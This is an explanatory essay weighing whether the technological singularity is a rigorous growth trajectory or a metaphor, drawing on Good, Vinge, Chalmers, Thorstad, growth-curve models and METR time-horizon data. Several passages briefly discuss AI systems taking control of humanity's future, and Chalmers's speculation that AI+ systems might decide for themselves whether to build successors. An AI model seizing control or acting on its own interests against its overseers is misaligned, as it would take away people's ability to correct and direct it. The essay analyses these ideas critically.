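# Is the technological singularity a rigorous trajectory or a metaphor?

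## What the singularity is said to be, and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which progress, driven by machine intelligence, becomes explosive or impossible to foresee. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which people build a machine good enough at research to help design a better one, that machine helps design the next, and each round goes faster or further than the last. Some writers treat this as a forecast, with a curve and a date, while others use the word loosely for any change too large to picture in advance.

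In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary finite value, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam (1958) applied the word to technology in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for his fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about ever faster change that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or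 after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extends exponential trends in computing and sets the date at 2045.

### Three claims under one word

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity", and the term has gained more meanings since. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine. One is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Anyone testing the idea can reduce the nine to three claims.

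The boldest claim is that some quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. An equation in which this happens has a finite-time singularity. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of the singularity, but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. A weaker claim is that progress accelerates sharply but stays finite, so that decades of change fit into years or months. A third claim is that the future becomes unpredictable. Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

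Any of these could be true without the others. Sandberg describes an economic model, due to Hamacher, in which the price and quantity of a product adjust to each other step by step. For some supply and demand curves the result is chaotic. Small uncertainties about the starting point grow exponentially, so forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon, even though price and quantity do not grow explosively. He also sketches a case without acceleration, in which machine intelligence rises linearly while human intelligence stays constant. People are still shocked when machines overtake them, because they are bad at telling apart levels of ability far below their own.

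In a 2007 Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided singularity thinkers into schools of accelerating change, event horizon (unpredictability) and intelligence explosion, and pointed out that the strong versions of their claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that those machines will not speed up the trend and that the world will stay predictable after they arrive. A steeply rising graph may therefore support the claim about acceleration, but it does not support the claim about infinity, and it counts somewhat against the claim of unpredictability.

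### Five growth curves

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Logistic growth starts out like an exponential and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

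The table shows one example of each. All five start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Logistic (ceiling of 10) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 5.06 | 9.66 |
| Exponential | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.39 | 148 |
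| Super-exponential (double exponential) | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 595 | about 10^64 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 100 | no value | no value |

Three of the rows come from a single equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant (0.1 in the table) and p is the growth exponent. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1. Any p above 1 gives a hyperbolic curve with a finite-time singularity. The hyperbolic row has p = 2, which gives A = 10/(10 - t). Its first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The doubling times add up to 10 years in the limit, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

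The double exponential grows by a different rule, dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm. It reaches about 10^64 by year 50 but remains finite in every later year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) emphasizes this difference. Recent models of AI progress mostly use the equation with the power p, in which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, so a reader can easily and mistakenly conclude that this is true of all faster-than-exponential growth.

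Ord derives the logistic curve by subtracting a damping term from exponential growth: dA/dt = kA - kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10, the damping removes a tenth of the growth when A is 1, half when A is 5, and all of it when A is 10.

This also explains why the curves look so alike at the start. Whatever bends a curve away from the exponential depends on A, and has little effect until A has changed a lot. After one year the five curves are within about 1 per cent of each other. After five years the exponential and the logistic still differ by less than 2 per cent, although the exponential grows without limit and the logistic never passes 10. That difference is too small to detect with a measurement error of 5 per cent.

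METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, defined as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of leading models since 2019 and found that they doubled every seven months, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. That curve also fitted well, and the paper estimated from it that growth began to slow in June 2025.

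They then built a second model, which multiplies one logistic curve for the underlying language model by another for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, after which METR's rises steeply and theirs flattens. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone cannot exclude either view. Their simple logistic curve has a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they concede that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimise that error while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's plot up to the model Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the shape is still exponential. That cannot settle the dispute, because both projections look exponential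 up to that point. Only measurements from the second half of 2026 onwards can distinguish between them.

### The loop, and what slows it

Recursive self-improvement is supposed to explain why the growth curve bends upwards: AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Ord uses the term very broadly. It covers cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where they do none, and loops that fizzle out as well as loops that explode. This breadth is useful because it separates the question of whether the loop exists from the question of how strong it is.

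*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), defines recursion more narrowly. It distinguishes the thing that gets better from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In a method called STaR, for example, a language model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter picks some of them, and the model trains on those. The model improves, but the procedure stays as its designers wrote it. In the survey's terms, recursion in the full sense begins when the improver gets better as well. The survey warns that a gain in one round does not guarantee another in the next, and that an AI system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

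Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three versions of the loop, which run through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each round takes only as long as training a new model, whereas expanding chip production means building factories.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones cost more. Sandberg cites an extreme version, Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the money spent, so exponentially growing budgets produce findings at only a constant rate.

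Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion. Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If it takes three times as much, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. But if it takes only 1.5 times as much, each doubling takes three quarters of the time of the one before. If the first doubling took one year, infinitely many doublings would then be complete in four years. Returns diminish in all three cases, because every doubling takes more research than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast returns diminish compared with how fast the supply of research grows.

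Diminishing returns of this regular kind slow progress but never stop it, as Ord notes of the standard economic models, whereas the ceiling of a logistic curve stops it at some level.

"Efficiency" here means how much a system gets done with a given amount of computing power. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so ten times as many chips, running algorithms three times as efficient, give thirty times the effective compute. The measure is convenient because modellers can use it to represent AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, and because it can stand in for the number of artificial researchers at work. But it does not measure intelligence. Ord remarks that a model built on it describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet modelled the intelligence explosion proper.

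### What would make it a rigorous trajectory

Talk of a singularity is a checkable claim only if it meets five requirements. These requirements are the standard for judging all the evidence in the following sections.

1. A named quantity. "Progress" and "intelligence" are too vague until someone says how to put numbers on them. World population, output per person, effective compute and time horizon all qualify.
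2. A law for how the quantity changes. It has to say what the growth depends on, as dA/dt = kA^p does.
3. Parameters that researchers can estimate. In the hyperbolic row of the table, an initial growth rate of 11 per cent in place of 10 brings the date of infinity forward from year 10 to about year 9. A date is worth no more than the estimates behind it.
4. A stated range of validity, meaning the stretch of time or of capability over which the law should hold.
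5. An observation that would refute it.

A growth equation that runs to infinity may still be a good model of the years before that point, provided its author says where it stops applying. Sandberg compares such equations to theories of gravity, which also contain singularities. Physicists use those theories anyway because they know the singularities mark the limits of the theory. Sandberg values growth models less for their predictions than for forcing people to show their assumptions.

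*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) is a direct attempt to meet the standard. It defines an AI singularity as a measure of capability becoming infinite in finite time, distinguishes this from very fast growth that does not, and looks for tests that can be run on records of electric power, data bandwidth and benchmark scores. It leaves open whether anyone has a capability measure worth using in this framework.

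Vinge's essay meets part of the standard for a rigorous trajectory, perhaps more than its reputation suggests. It gives a window, 2005 to 2030, and says that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. But it has no law connecting machine intelligence to the speed of progress, and it rules out such laws for the period after the singularity.

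METR's exponential, by contrast, meets all five requirements. The quantity is the time horizon, the law is a constant doubling time, and the parameter to estimate is the length of that doubling time. The range ends where the test tasks end, which was at 16 hours of human work for the set in use in August 2026, and a lasting plateau would refute the law. Yet it is not a theory of the singularity, because it contains no feedback. The curve would look the same if human researchers did all the work of improving AI. A rigorous singularity claim needs a law in which the capability of AI systems raises the rate of their own improvement, and evidence for that link as well as for the curve.

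## The case that the singularity is a metaphor

Vernor Vinge, who gave the singularity its name, regarded the name as a metaphor. Replying to critics in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he explained that he had taken the word from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to suggest "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He thought the word's greatest weakness was probably its false suggestion that something becomes infinite.

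So both sides can agree that the word is figurative. They disagree about whether a definite claim is left without the figure of speech.

### What Ulam and Vinge borrowed

Ulam's 1958 tribute to von Neumann provides little support for a theory of the singularity. It has only one sentence on the subject, and because that sentence paraphrases a conversation, nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) also admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste.

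Still, both men knew that "essential singularity" is a technical term. Near zero, the function 1/z grows towards infinity, whereas e^(1/z), which has an essential singularity there, comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any region around zero, however small. Read literally, the phrase suggests unpredictability more than runaway growth, though "essential" may only have meant "fundamental".

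One page later, Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, and it cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but they fit together, since a forecaster extends the past forwards and the singularity is where the extension fails. This reading does not require any quantity to become infinite, and Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

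Vinge added machine intelligence to the idea. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage, in which he says the coming change is as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was concerned partly as a novelist, and wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

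Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that people must discard their models and that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". These two ideas are easy to confuse, but a failed model is a different problem from a blocked view. Vinge (2005) came close to separating them in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where "some regularity property is lost", and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

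### Failed equations and hidden regions

An infinity in an equation usually means that the equation is being used outside its range, as an example from aerodynamics shows. At low speeds, engineers can calculate the pressure differences around a wing simply. For higher speeds, they use the Prandtl–Glauert rule, which multiplies the result by 1/√(1 - M²), where M is the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The multiplier is 1.25 at M = 0.6, about 1.7 at M = 0.8 and about 7 at M = 0.99. At M = 1 it is infinite, yet aircraft fly through the speed of sound without meeting infinite pressure. The rule applies only when the wing disturbs the air slightly, and near the speed of sound the disturbance is too large.

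Johansen and Sornette found finite-time singularities in equations for population and economic growth. Sandberg quotes them as saying that such singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This leaves open which way the change will go. Sandberg also describes a model by Taagepera that links population, technology and natural resources, in which growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run short early, the population levels off and then probably declines. If the population becomes large while resources remain, its growth becomes doubly exponential. A hyperbolic curve is therefore a reason to expect that the curve will stop applying, but without further evidence it is no reason to expect superhuman machines.

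The comparison with black holes has a different difficulty, because a black hole has both an event horizon and a singularity. No light escapes from inside the event horizon. The singularity lies at the centre, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". General relativity fails at the centre but works at the horizon, so physicists can calculate what happens to an object after it falls through, even though they will never see it happen.

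Vinge's 1983 simile correctly places the singularity at the center of a black hole, but later writers have often moved it to the edge. A summary in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* has him comparing the arrival of superintelligence to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". *The Singularity*, an article in *Cosmos and History*, takes his term to refer to an event horizon. This matters because a horizon would leave existing theories intact. Economists and computer scientists could still reason about what lies beyond it, even if they could not yet check their answers. They could eventually check them by waiting for the future to arrive, whereas observers outside a black hole never receive a signal from inside.

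Hanson pressed Vinge on this point, complaining that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain date. Vinge was still drawn to the strong claim but defended only a mild one, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He even allowed that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with processes outside its awareness supplying extraordinarily good intuition.

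Hanson said he was mostly satisfied and that the central issue was now timing. In another message, which Lorrey (1998) quoted on the same mailing list, he wrote less politely that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That claim may well be true, but it includes no growth law and would be hard to refute, since almost any large change would confirm it.

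### How the meanings multiplied

Quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction show how quickly the word's meaning drifted. In 1989 the writer Marc Stiegler used it for a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. By 2011 *The New Yorker* was using it for the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind, or stronger. That definition includes neither a feedback loop nor a failure of prediction, and it applies the word to what Vinge had regarded as the singularity's cause.

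Sandberg's nine definitions and Yudkowsky's three schools were both attempts to clarify what "singularity" means. Sandberg found that the definitions also differed on whether the singularity would happen to one machine or the whole economy, at the speed of computers or over historical ages, and as an event or a long process. Some of the nine cannot be measured at all. One is a transition to a higher level of organisation, such as humanity merging into a "super-organism", which Sandberg says is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. He reports that some critics would drop the word "singularity" entirely.

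In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the different schools of thought about the singularity together into "Singularity paste". He wanted each version to have premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. The Extropians, a techno-optimist movement, had once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to follow from that definition.

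Mixing definitions also makes the idea hard to refute. A believer who cannot defend infinite growth can fall back on fast growth, and then on the claim that the future will be surprising. Almost any imaginable future would satisfy at least one of the nine definitions.

### The charge of faith

Some critics think the singularity's vagueness is a smaller problem than its working as a religious belief. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci discusses the expectations that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent and that people will "upload" their minds into machines. He traces both to the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture.

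According to Geraci and Robinson, he compared the popular science of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with apocalyptic writings such as Revelation and 4 Ezra, and found that the modern authors had borrowed their structure. He adds that other approaches to intelligent machines are common in Japan, as one would expect if religious inheritance had shaped the Western version. This is decent evidence about why the story took the form it did and why it spread, but not much evidence about how fast AI systems will improve.

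Readers who see the singularity as a metaphor can point to Kurzweil's own statements. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, calls the singularity humanity's "destiny" and expects intelligence to fill the universe. He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

Philosophers made a separate argument in 2012, about whether belief in the singularity is justified. They put the singularity in the same class as reported miracles, events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time. Believing in such an event is reasonable only with a proof from secure premises or good empirical evidence, and they argue that believers in the singularity have neither. The believers' case starts from the premise that AI will reach the human level. That premise is uncertain because human minds might conceivably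 perform computations that no ordinary computer can, in which case AI built on ordinary computers would never reach that level. The conclusion can be no more certain than the premise. Believers also haven't explained how superhuman intelligence differs from the human kind. The philosophers conclude that believers are fideists, people who hold a view on faith, whether or not the singularity eventually happens.

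Requiring proof, as this argument does, is too strict. The mere logical possibility that minds can do things computers can't rules out certainty, which no forecast has anyway, and hardly changes the probabilities. Requiring evidence was fairer. Since then, METR's time-horizon measurements have shown AI systems completing longer and longer pieces of skilled work, which bears directly on the disputed premise. The measurements do not show that such systems will go on to accelerate their own improvement.

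The technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover and argues that, if none has any basis in evidence, the expectation is closer to a religious belief, "a myth". Two of the five are that intelligence can expand without limit and that superintelligence could solve most human problems. An intelligence explosion needs neither, because capability could accelerate sharply and then stop at a ceiling far above the human level, with most human problems unsolved. Kelly's objection that intelligence has more than one dimension is more serious, because it means that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can be plotted on the vertical axis of the graph.

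Other critics dispute the promise of immortality. Suppose a computer makes two copies of a person's brain. The copies are two different people, so they cannot both be the original, and neither has the better claim. A single copy would be the same kind of thing as either of these, so uploading would not save anyone from death. This argument, if correct, undermines the hope of living forever as software, but it does not affect projections of AI's growth.

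### Appeal and truth

Vinge said he suspected that he had taken up the subject in the hope that careful reasoning about machines would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He commented on Yudkowsky's enthusiasm by observing that many successful ideologies had presented their goal as both good and inevitable, and that this works whether or not the claims are true. He added that the claims are sometimes true, and that people have to watch what actually happens.

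That reply to the religious reading seems right, with one qualification. If many people believe in the singularity because they wish to escape death, then the number of believers is poor evidence for it. But their motives don't weaken an argument or a measurement that would persuade someone who dreaded the conclusion.

A grand vision can also be testable. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought itself, and in 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Because 2025 has passed, we can reject this forecast without a theory of religion.

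Vinge also offered tests, though looser ones. In his 1998 replies he imagined a world without a singularity, in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power adds the same fixed amount. He conceded that he could not quantify "effectiveness", but he named a symptom to watch for. If engineers began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming step by step, fit that description well, and they came to dominate image recognition from 2012. The prediction was good, but it only weakly supports a singularity, because neural networks could dominate computing just as thoroughly in a world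 where progress levels off.

Fisher and Severini think that the assumptions behind the singularity persist even though people use the term less. They write that singularity talk went out of fashion partly because its mysticism embarrassed people who otherwise agreed with it. They divide those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which considers the transformation inevitable, and a weak camp, which considers it likely. Even in the weak camp they find traces of teleology, the belief that history has a built-in destination, citing Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014). They also argue that this belief creates pressure to reach the destination first, so it may help bring about the transformation.

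The charge of teleology is a strong objection to calling the singularity inevitable. It is weaker against a conditional claim, such as that research will accelerate if its returns are high enough, because measuring the returns could show that the condition fails. A modeller can still introduce teleology by choosing which trend to extend and how far.

Modellers have given the word a narrow meaning. Ord and the 2025 *Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* both use it only for a vertical asymptote, a date at which a curve goes to infinity. In this sense the word is no longer a metaphor, and the religious reading does not apply. But Vinge disowned this meaning, so proving that an equation has an asymptote would not support his claim that the future becomes harder to know.

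## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its philosophical critics

The intelligence explosion is a narrower claim than the singularity, and it rests on an argument that readers can check step by step. I. J. Good gave it in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. In outline:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
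2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's reasoning is sound up to the claim that the machine could design even better machines, which is where his abstract stops. The explosion is a further step, and Good gives no separate reason for it in the passage. He also declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from his argument.

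The philosopher David Chalmers filled part of the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Since it can design a better machine than any that people can design, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on without end.

An endless series of improvements may add up to little. Suppose the first machine scores 150 on some scale, and its successors score 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine beats its designer, but none reaches 200. The argument also includes no assumption about how long each round of improvement takes. If each took twice as long as the one before, progress would become very slow. Good's argument leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too fast and the rounds don't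 become too slow.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers retells a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. These include training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that it would, because the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different from training teachers.

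*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) identifies another hidden premise, that something must reliably recognise improvements even as a self-improving system changes how it represents problems and evaluates solutions. A language model that trains only on its own output has no reliable way to do this. In the ideal case it stays the same, and in practice it may drift or lose diversity. To improve, it needs a corrective signal based on a standard that imitating itself cannot supply. The paper allows that AI systems might acquire such a signal, but denies that generating text and retraining on it already amounts to the self-improvement loop Good had in mind.

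### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades after that, unless what he calls a defeater prevents one of these steps.

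He expects AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do so faster. He later gave this argument a secondary role, partly because the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary fluke. Only creatures that have evolved intelligence can consider the question, so their existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolved easily.

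AI leads to AI+ if people build it by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent either. Machine learning does seem extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems were built with machine learning, so this part of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

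The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain is only about 21 per cent, even after infinitely many generations. Good's premises allow both cases, but only the steady gains produce an explosion.

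Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold only for some type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any capacity, such as his example of programming ability, if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that capacity. An explosion in programming ability would matter to people to the extent that other abilities, such as doing science, rose with it.

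Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin, however. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 per cent, and he points out that Alan Turing, who differed relatively little from an average person, could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal point but leaves open whether such generations will exist. Chalmers knew this, and was disappointed that none of the commentators in a 26-article symposium concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it.

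### What could stop it

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include wars, technological accidents and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build more intelligent machines and attempts to stop others from building them. AI+ systems might themselves decide that creating successors is not in their interests. A single AI+ that wanted successors might be enough to restart the process, unless other AI+ systems were already there to restrain it.

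Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though far from certain. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the American government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

An argument that holds only in the absence of defeaters could become irrefutable, since a believer can blame any failure on a defeater. Chalmers reduces this risk by defining defeaters narrowly. He excludes diminishing returns and an upper limit on intelligence just above the human level. Either would show that the capacity for an explosion never existed, and so would refute his argument. Resource shortages are less clear, and he admits in a footnote that a shortage could count either as preventing machines from using a capacity or as showing that they lack it.

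### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Many critics of the singularity have attacked the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines will soon reach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants both the concept and the forecast for the sake of argument and attacks the claims about growth in machine intelligence.

Thorstad states the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. To show how much growth this requires, he notes that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, describes a model in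 which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The first is that the growth it requires is implausible in advance, so its proponents bear the burden of proof and must do more than show that it is possible. The second is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. AI researchers may have better memories than human researchers, but they would face the same shrinking supply of easy ideas.

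Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If nine tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building factories and generating electricity are plausible candidates for the slow tenth. Hardware also faces physical limits. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes overheating harder to avoid.

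Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in weather prediction, protein folding and chess ratings, among other measures. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing power.

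These reasons differ in strength. The fishing argument does not rule out an explosion by itself, because better AI also supplies more research. Thorstad claims only that diminishing returns put heavy downward pressure on growth over many rounds. That is true, but whether the pressure is enough to prevent an explosion has to be measured. The bottleneck example is also a limited objection, because a tenfold speed-up would be enormous by ordinary standards, though far short of infinite.

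Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon now meets that challenge, but not his larger demand for evidence that fast growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that proportionality lasts through a long process of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such systems. If design ability is what counts, the gap between Turing and an average person was arguably huge, so the example no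 longer shows a small difference having a large effect. This criticism of the example is the most damaging part of Thorstad's paper because it leaves the crucial premise with almost no support.

Bostrom's argument starts from a formula in which the growth rate of intelligence equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant optimization power. If so, recalcitrance has been falling in proportion to 1/I, where I is intelligence. Once the systems do their own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to I. Dividing I by 1/I gives I², so the equation becomes dI/dt = kI², which is hyperbolic growth.

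Thorstad replies that the history is wrong. The effort needed to keep doubling the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and intelligence did not double each time the hardware did. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, in which case Bostrom's own formula gives growth slower than exponential. Thorstad finds Bostrom's other reasons either modest or circular. For instance, engineers would probably find quick improvements to the first simulated brain, but nothing suggests that these would continue all the way to superintelligence. The suggestion that one clever software insight might be enough is circular because it assumes what it is meant to support.

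*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) had already used Bostrom's terms to argue against him. It claims that improving algorithms alone meets too much recalcitrance to cause an explosion, and that growth depends on hardware and data, which cost more to acquire as a system advances. The paper does not call this argument decisive. The argument, like Thorstad's, depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises, and data about chips cannot show how quickly it rises for algorithms.

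### What survives the criticism

Some defenders have conceded part of the critics' case. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could still change the capabilities of language models and similar systems quickly enough to matter for safety.

The forum post *rebooting the singularity* makes a similar argument. It discusses a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, which separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying. The paper also defends strong growth on empirical grounds, so it concedes less than *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*

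Ord gives several reasons why a weaker explosion would still be dangerous, even without machines a thousand times more intelligent than people. Faster progress in AI would probably outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A few months' head start would also give a developer a bigger lead over its rivals.

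Thorstad anticipated this retreat and thinks it weakens the case that AI threatens human survival. If AI systems improve more slowly, rivals have time to catch up, which makes it harder to argue that one system would take control of the world. Less powerful systems may be unable to destroy humanity even if they try. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. These are good objections to confident predictions of extinction, but they don't show that rapid, finite acceleration is unlikely.

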